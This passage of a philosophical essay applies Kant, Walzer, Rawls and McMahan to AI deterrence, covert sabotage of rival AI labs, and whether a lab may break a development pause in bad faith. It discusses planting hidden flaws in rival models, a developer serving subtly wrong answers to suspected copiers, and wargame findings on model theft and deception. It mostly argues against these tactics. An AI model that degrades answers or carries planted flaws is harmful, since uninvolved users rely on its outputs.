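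Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer. The racer has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it learns which methods would provoke the strongest response. They also expect fear of sabotage to push states towards inspections, since a wary state won't accept a halt that nobody can enforce. That last point is fair, and it makes the threat a means to an agreement. The choice of threat therefore matters, because some threats would spoil the agreement they are supposed to produce.

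Other critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks recursion could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years, and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. But poor visibility is a bigger problem when states' policy is to attack based on what they observe.

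Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, questioned whether one country could get far enough ahead for any of this to matter. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put numbers on the dispute, taking China as the state that feels threatened:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
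| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the US backs down and doesn't risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The first figure is the chance that China will believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is about to lose its power. Delaney also separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other from the recommendation that they should. The recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much a delay would help with safety.

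In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to find and stop. They accept that deterrence raises the risk of escalation, but argue that an unrestrained race does too, and that deterrence may buy time for safety research. In October 2026, Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless research in a nuclear-armed country, and that they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Still, they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

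In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) undermine the case for striking. They argue that the race has no finish line, because AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If Arbel and Tokson are right, a state that attacks to prevent permanent domination is responding to an unlikely threat. They also warn that talk of a race could persuade a frightened state to strike. They admit that self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead, and it is also what worries Hendrycks most.

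Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would have little to gain from one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances. This approach is nearly the opposite of leaving projects exposed to sabotage. Delaney notes that anyone who favours MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of computer security. But weaker security would also make models easier to steal, and sabotaging the original data centre would not stop a stolen copy. Resilience is closer to the citizens' militia that Kant exempts from his ban on standing armies, since a laboratory's ability to survive an attack threatens nobody.

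### How trailing players behaved

No state has yet faced this choice, but people have acted it out in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024.

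The races in the games often ended with an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cyberattacks were common throughout, mostly for espionage, and the theft of models or research secrets was among the most frequent events. Attacks on the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Players found it hard to cooperate, and deception was common even after they agreed to slow down.

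The number of games makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It comes from what three facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer. Players who order an attack in a game also don't risk their own cities, and the organisers designed the exercise partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Still, the evidence suggests that reasonable people in a losing position find force attractive, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. It gives less support to their hope that the prospect of force would stop the leader in time.

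The facilitators' main conclusion was that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments is critical to a good outcome. They worried less about China winning when such an agreement protected Western states. Kant's fifth article contains roughly the same guarantee. A state that is behind has less reason to strike if it trusts that guarantee.

Delaney suggests that the United States could make the promise believable by writing into its models' instructions that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the rule was in the model.

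### An announced threat

Kant's positive principle of publicity can't justify deterrence without a full explanation of the principle, which he left for another occasion. He adds it to his publicity test near the end of *Perpetual Peace*, saying that maxims that need publicity to achieve their aim agree with both right and politics. Deterrence appears to meet this condition because people must know about a threat to be deterred by it, but the same is true of a robber's threat. Kant's reason for the principle is that such maxims succeed by removing people's mistrust, whereas threats succeed by frightening them.

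More depends on what would trigger the attack. A threat to disable any project, including one's own, that lets AI design its successors without inspection is easier to defend than a threat to attack anyone who gets too far ahead. The rival knows how to avoid an attack under the inspection rule, and the rule applies equally to the state that announces it. Kant rejected the policy of attacking whoever gets too far ahead, and it would have the effect he described, since the leader would hide its work, fortify it or hurry.

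Hendrycks and Khoja defend a degree of vagueness. They point out that American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that laws often use words like "reasonable". But courts decide what is reasonable, and no court could do so here. A vague threat may still deter, but a rival can't learn from it how to be safe, and the state making the threat can change the limits whenever it likes.

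Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is coercive and that threatening sabotage in response is self-defence. Their reply justifies threats only against a state that is really making such a bid. A precise condition for sabotage that applies equally to both sides lets others judge whether a state is doing so, so precision helps justify the threat as well as serving a tactical purpose. Between companies under the same law, a threat to damage a competitor's work is a crime.

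### A covert attack

Outside war, a secret attack on a rival's computers is forcible interference, though it isn't necessarily treachery. An ambush surprises the enemy without abusing his trust, and a state that has promised nothing may break no promise by attacking secretly. Such an attack also fails two conditions that Orend finds in Kant's account of when a state may use force: the state should first try peaceful means, and it should openly declare what it is doing.

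Secrecy also defeats some of the attack's purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage discourages racing whatever its source. They also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line, but an attack can't do this if the victim doesn't know who was behind it. A laboratory whose machines fail for no known reason may blame a faulty part, a criminal gang or the wrong government, and it won't know what it is supposed to stop doing.

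An attack becomes treachery if the attacker abuses a position of trust to carry it out, for instance by sending saboteurs as inspectors, or uses the incident channel to deny responsibility. The rival would then have good reason to refuse the next inspector and ignore the next call, even a truthful one about an accident.

### Hidden defects

Planting a concealed flaw in a rival's data, software or hardware is the nearest counterpart to poisoning. Unlike a sword, poison reaches the victim through something he has to rely on, such as a well, and it also reaches anyone else who drinks from it. A flawed model could likewise harm hospitals, banks and other users who have no part in the rivalry. If the saboteur acted because the rival's model was dangerous, a hidden flaw could easily make it more dangerous.

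Hidden sabotage damages a later peace more than an ordinary attack does, because anyone can see that a data centre has been destroyed, but nobody can show that a system contains no more hidden flaws. Even if the saboteur handed over a complete list, its former enemy would still wonder what was missing. It would also suspect the machines used for verification. Delaney observes that China might merely claim to have tampered with American models, and that this could be enough to stop the US from trusting them for sensitive purposes. Such a false claim would be very easy to make, and nearly impossible to retract.

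Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010, is the best-known real case. It damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and spread to computers in many other countries. Five years later, Iran signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers and accepted extensive inspections. So hidden sabotage doesn't make agreement impossible, contrary to Kant's strongest claim. But centrifuges are simpler than AI models, and engineers can replace a damaged one and check that the new one spins properly.

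A developer might also be tempted to sabotage a rival through its own service, by giving subtly wrong answers to accounts it suspects of copying its model. Some of those accounts will belong to honest customers, who will act on the answers. Refusing to serve suspected accounts protects the model just as well without deceiving anyone.

### Violence against staff

Delaney lists the repeated assassination of leading researchers among the things a threatened state might do, without recommending it. The list runs from least to most severe, and assassination comes before conventional missile strikes on data centres. This order may be right if the steps are ranked by how likely they are to start a war. Kant would rank them differently because his limits on conduct toward an enemy concern the kind of means used, not the amount of force. An open strike on an empty building could therefore be permissible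 in a war where a single assassination was not.

Killing researchers also removes people a later agreement would need. They know what their laboratory has built, and foreign colleagues who have met them at conferences may believe them when they describe it. Threatening their families would have much the same effect, since nobody can trust a scientist speaking under duress.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on that programme have included killings as well as Stuxnet. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Iran's parliament was already considering a law to enrich more uranium and restrict inspections, and it passed the law within days. By February 2021, international inspectors had lost part of their access.

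## Whether extreme danger cancels the limits

Losing inspectors does serious harm if the two sides will need an agreement later. But suppose a reckless developer is about to finish a system that would kill everyone, or that would give its owner permanent control over everyone else. Then there would be no later agreement to protect, and a rival that could stop the developer by treachery would seem to have every reason to do so.

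This objection succeeds against the trust reading of the sixth article, which forbids treachery only for the sake of a later peace. Kant forbids treacherous means because they lead to a war of extermination, which would bring perpetual peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity". A critic can reply that if treachery were the only way to prevent humanity's extermination, Kant's own reason for the ban would justify breaking it.

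Permanent control is a different danger from extinction. Kant thought that no state could rule the world for long, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and a "soulless despotism" eventually declines into anarchy. People living under a despot might therefore hope for a later peace. But a ruler who used AI systems to watch and police everyone might not lose power over distant territory the way an eighteenth-century monarch did, so there is less reason for that hope now.

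### Kant on justice and the perishing world

In the first part of the appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant defends the Latin proverb *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done, though the world perish". His German version is milder, saying that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish because of it, which lets him add that the world "will certainly not come to an end" for having fewer evil people in it.

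Kant takes the proverb to mean that those in power must never deny anyone's rights, whether out of dislike for that person or out of sympathy for others, "whatever the physical consequences may be". It doesn't entitle people to press their own rights as hard as they can. A laboratory that broke faith to save humanity would be acting out of sympathy for others, which Kant rules out as a reason for denying rights. Later in the appendix he says that helping people is only a conditional duty, while respecting their rights is unconditional. Anyone who wants to enjoy "the sweet feeling of beneficence" must first be certain of not having violated anyone's rights.

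Part of Kant's argument is that human reason can't trace the whole chain of causes well enough to predict whether an action will turn out well, but it can tell us our duty. This is a good argument against a ruler who breaks a treaty for some distant benefit, but a weaker one against someone who has strong evidence of a disaster a few weeks away.

Kant doesn't quite face the objection, since the people who are harmed by justice in his discussion are rogues and rulers. An uncontrollable AI would also kill the innocent, including everyone whose rights the ban on treachery protects. Still, his phrase about physical consequences leaves little doubt that he would have said the limits still hold. He could also explain why his warning about the graveyard of the human race doesn't count against him. The sixth article forbids states to use certain means, but it doesn't require them to prevent extermination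 by whatever means will work, so if a developer keeps faith and its rival then destroys the world, the rival has done the wrong.

In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant considers a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save his own life. Kant says no penal law could deter him, because the death it threatens is less certain than drowning. A court therefore can't punish him, but he has still done wrong. Extreme danger may thus excuse someone from punishment without giving him a right to do what he did.

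### Walzer, Rawls and the bombing of German cities

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, allows the exception that Kant refuses. Walzer calls it a supreme emergency. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Imminent defeat isn't enough, because defeat can mean anything from paying reparations to the murder of millions. Even in a supreme emergency, leaders may not attack innocent people while they have other means of fighting and winning. Walzer thinks the prospect of a Nazi victory met the standard. With some hesitation, he would extend the exception to a single nation that faced enslavement or extermination.

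His main example is Britain's decision, late in 1940, to bomb German cities. France had fallen, and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could attack Germany. They could fly effectively only at night and could reliably hit nothing smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the aircraft attacked their targets, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

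Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi triumph. He thinks the victims keep their rights even in the emergency, and that leaders who make the wager override those rights and are guilty of it.

By the summer of 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the emergency was over. Churchill acknowledged in July that their entry had opened other possibilities, but the raids continued, and the large majority of the civilians they killed died after the emergency had ended. Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011) defends Walzer's exception as tightly limited and consistent with the rest of his theory. In practice, however, Britain kept using its emergency measure for nearly three years after the reason for it had gone.

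Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, starts closer to Kant but still allows an exception. He draws heavily on Kant's idea of a peaceful federation, and he thinks a just people should fight in a way that shows the enemy what kind of peace it wants, because nations long remember how a war was fought and ended. Yet his supreme emergency exemption permits direct attacks on civilians in the worst cases. He thinks Britain could claim it from the fall of France until, at the latest, the Soviet victory at Stalingrad in early 1943. He concludes that it didn't cover the bombing of Dresden in 1945 and that the United States could never claim it against Japan.

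Rawls can allow the exemption because, unlike Kant, he doesn't deduce his principles from practical reason. He looks for principles that liberal and other decent peoples would endorse on reflection, and such peoples might well endorse one that lets them survive. Soderberg explains in *John Rawls on Just War* that the exemption applies to democracies fighting what Rawls calls outlaw states.

Walzer and Rawls argue that extreme danger can justify bombing cities. If they are right, an absolute ban on treachery becomes harder to defend, because making a false offer to a reckless company seems a much smaller wrong than burning a city full of people who have threatened nobody.

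### McMahan against categorical limits

McMahan argues against categorical limits without relying on supreme emergencies. Ripstein holds that whole classes of people are never legitimate targets because they aren't part of the war. McMahan imagines a hundred soldiers fighting an unjust war who have lost all their weapons. Ten civilians are bringing them ten guns each, and the defenders can stop the civilians only with artillery. In another case, medics are on their way to treat wounded aggressors, most of whom will then be fit to fight again in the morning. McMahan argues that asking whether the civilians or medics are "part of the war" can't settle whether the defenders may kill them, though he doesn't claim that killing them is obviously permissible.

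McMahan is more definite that an academic physicist who would otherwise build an atom bomb for the Nazis is a legitimate target. An AI researcher working on an uncontrollable system differs from this physicist, who would be arming people who meant to kill. The researcher would probably be making a mistake that a warning could correct. Even if McMahan's argument justified an open attack, Kant would still forbid sending an assassin.

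McMahan makes a similar complaint about Ripstein's ban on starting wars, which would forbid even a brief raid to rescue people from torture. Ripstein allows intervention once a regime has become so barbarous that it has no legal order left. McMahan calls this "conceptual gerrymandering", since many societies have kept slaves while having working courts. Someone might argue that a developer about to destroy the world can no longer be a party to any peace, so deceiving it isn't treachery. The same complaint would apply, because this argument redescribes the deception without showing that it is right.

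McMahan agrees that the ban on treachery binds both sides in a war, but such a ban can still have exceptions. His account of proportionality provides a useful test for any claimed exception. The law of war weighs harm to civilians against military advantage, but he points out that an advantage has value only in relation to what it is for. A laboratory that wants to deceive a rival must therefore show more than that the deception would put it ahead. If its own system is nearly as dangerous as the rival's, getting ahead is worth very little.

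### How certain the danger must be

Walzer says that the more certain a Nazi victory seemed, the easier it was to justify the bombing, but he puts no figure on the chance of that victory. An AI developer would have to estimate both how likely its rival is to finish soon and how likely the finished system is to be uncontrollable. If it puts each at 70 per cent, and the two are independent, the chance of disaster is only about one in two. Because the developer competes with the rival, it also has a motive to set both figures high.

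Leaders have declared such emergencies too early. Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in the first months of the war, before the Allied armies had fought a battle. He wanted to override Norway's rights as a neutral country and mine its waters to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. Britain laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and the Germans, who had learned of the plan, invaded Norway the next day. Germany kept its ore supply, and Norway lost its independence.

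The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb thought they were racing Nazi Germany. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress, but by then other people controlled the programme, and the United States used the bomb on Japan. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger". A laboratory that broke a pause because of a false alarm might find its own project just as hard to stop.

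An emergency can also last too long to count as an exception. Walzer writes of nuclear deterrence that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". If developers spent years believing that one rival or another was months from causing a catastrophe, an exception for emergencies would cover nearly everything they did.

### Whether open means would do

Evidence strong enough to justify treachery would usually be strong enough to present to others. The laboratory could take it to a government, which may have lawful power to stop the training run, or to the rival's own staff. Unlike the Nazis, who wanted the outcome Britain feared, a reckless developer's employees don't want to die in an accident. They may still refuse to believe the warning, and a foreign government may refuse to act on it, but the laboratory has to try these open means before it can claim they have failed.

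Walzer rejects the usual defence of Hiroshima for a related reason. American leaders said the bomb prevented a bloodier end to the war, but the bloodshed they feared would have come from their own invasion and continued bombing. They were insisting on unconditional surrender and hadn't tried to negotiate. A developer would make the same mistake if it said it had to deceive its rivals or else race them recklessly.

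### Whether each rival could claim the exception

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether a society's enemies could also invoke the emergency exception. Rawls avoids this difficulty by reserving the exception for decent peoples that face outlaws, but AI developers have no agreed way to tell which of them are outlaws. McBride (2005), in *Kant's moral philosophy and the question of pre-emptive war*, argues that calling a state a rogue or an outlaw always depends partly on the labeller's own idea of international law, and that the practice is very self-serving. He thinks Rawls's treatment of outlaw states helped prepare the way for pre-emptive war.

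An American and a Chinese laboratory may each sincerely believe that the other is careless, and that it serves an authoritarian state, in the Chinese laboratory's case, or a bid to dominate the world, in the American one's. If both sign a pause and secretly keep training, each will have produced the danger that the other fears, and neither can ask an outside evaluator to test its hidden system.

The exception would also make honest pauses harder to arrange. In the first model of trust, a developer without verification needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose the rival cheats only in an emergency, but treats half of all pauses as emergencies. It would then hold back only half the time, below that threshold, and the developer would have no reason to sign.

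Walzer's exception is also harder for company managers to claim, because he bases it on the position of political leaders, who may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, to the moral law. He doesn't extend it to private individuals, who may attack only their attackers. Managers would have to say that they were acting for humanity, though humanity hasn't appointed them to do so.

### What happens if the exception is public

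The biggest difference between bombing and treachery is that announcing treachery in advance defeats it. Churchill told radio listeners in 1941 that the air force was making the German people suffer more every month, and this did not make the bombers any less destructive. He was less open about the targets, and as late as 1944 most people in Britain thought that the raids were aimed only at military ones. If a laboratory announced that it would use treachery in extreme danger, the rivals it most wanted to stop would refuse its offers. Announcing a policy of deceiving cheats would fail for the same reason.

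The exception therefore fails Kant's publicity test, which the bombing might pass. This difference weakens the argument that treachery must be permissible wherever bombing is, because treachery makes offers to stop less believable, and everyone else depends on such offers being believed.

A defender might reply that the rival wouldn't think of itself as reckless and so wouldn't expect the exception to apply to it, much as Korsgaard's murderer believes the householder's lie. But the exception depends on the laboratory's opinion of the rival. Trying open means first involves telling the rival that opinion, so a laboratory that has kept its fears quiet to make the trick work hasn't tried them.

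Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable have failed, rather than as proposing to change the laws of war. On this reading, we shouldn't expect a code of conduct to include the exception, and a developer couldn't cite it as a permission that its rivals had accepted.

### A pause signed in bad faith

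Suppose a laboratory believes that a rival is weeks from training a system nobody could control. The rival has dismissed the laboratory's warnings, and no government will act in time. The laboratory thinks it can prevent the disaster only by signing a joint six-month pause that it intends to break.

The emergency gives the laboratory a reason to sign the pause, but not a reason to break the pause afterward. The rival can't see the laboratory's intentions, so it will stop just as readily if the laboratory signs sincerely as if it plans to cheat. The best reason to cheat is probably that the rival will start again in six months, as recklessly as before, and that the laboratory must have a safe and more powerful system by then to stop it.

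Some invented figures show what this reason requires:

- **If both sides keep the pause,** there is a 40 per cent chance that it achieves nothing and the rival then finishes its system. That system is 50 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 20 per cent.
- **If the laboratory cheats and nobody finds out,** assume that its own system is certain to stop the rival. Cheating is then safer only if the laboratory's system, which it has built in secret and in a hurry, is less than 20 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe itself.
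- **If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival finds out and resumes at once,** discovery alone adds a risk of 15 per cent, even if the laboratory then abandons its own run. Its system must now be less than about 7 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe.

If the laboratory's system had only a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, cheating would carry a total risk of about 16 per cent, less than keeping the pause. But a racing laboratory has an incentive to overestimate its own system's safety, and it can't ask outsiders to check a project it has promised not to run.

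These arguments all depend on consequences, as do the doubts about how certain the danger is, whether open means would work, and how much the deception would harm other pauses. Together they make the excuse implausible in most circumstances a developer is likely to face. They can't rule it out, because someone can always describe a case in which deception would have better consequences.

Kant's own arguments don't depend on the figures. The laboratory would be exploiting an agreement to stop so that it could get ahead, acting on a principle it couldn't announce. It would also be putting its wish to help humanity before a duty Kant considers unconditional. Even if the rival's recklessness made it an unjust enemy, the ban on treachery would still protect it. These arguments hold even if the laboratory is right about everything, including that its lie would save the world, so anyone who relies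 on them alone must accept that the laboratory should keep its word and let the catastrophe happen.

That is very hard to accept, and Walzer's answer seems better than Kant's here. The laboratory would do wrong by breaking the pause, but keeping it would be worse. Kant's remarks about the plank allow him to say that no court should punish the laboratory, but not that it had a right to break the pause. For this case to arise, however, the laboratory would need to gather strong evidence within a few weeks about the rival's system, its own system and its own ability to keep the secret. No developer has published evidence of that kind about a competitor.

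Walzer's answer also bears on what the laboratory does afterwards. After the war, Britain withheld honours from Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing campaign, and Walzer sees some point in this as an acknowledgement that the bombing was wrong. A laboratory that had deceived a rival only to prevent a catastrophe would admit it once the danger had passed, accept the penalty and hand control of its new system to someone else. If it planned from the start to keep the system and sell access to it, the emergency was probably not its only reason for cheating.
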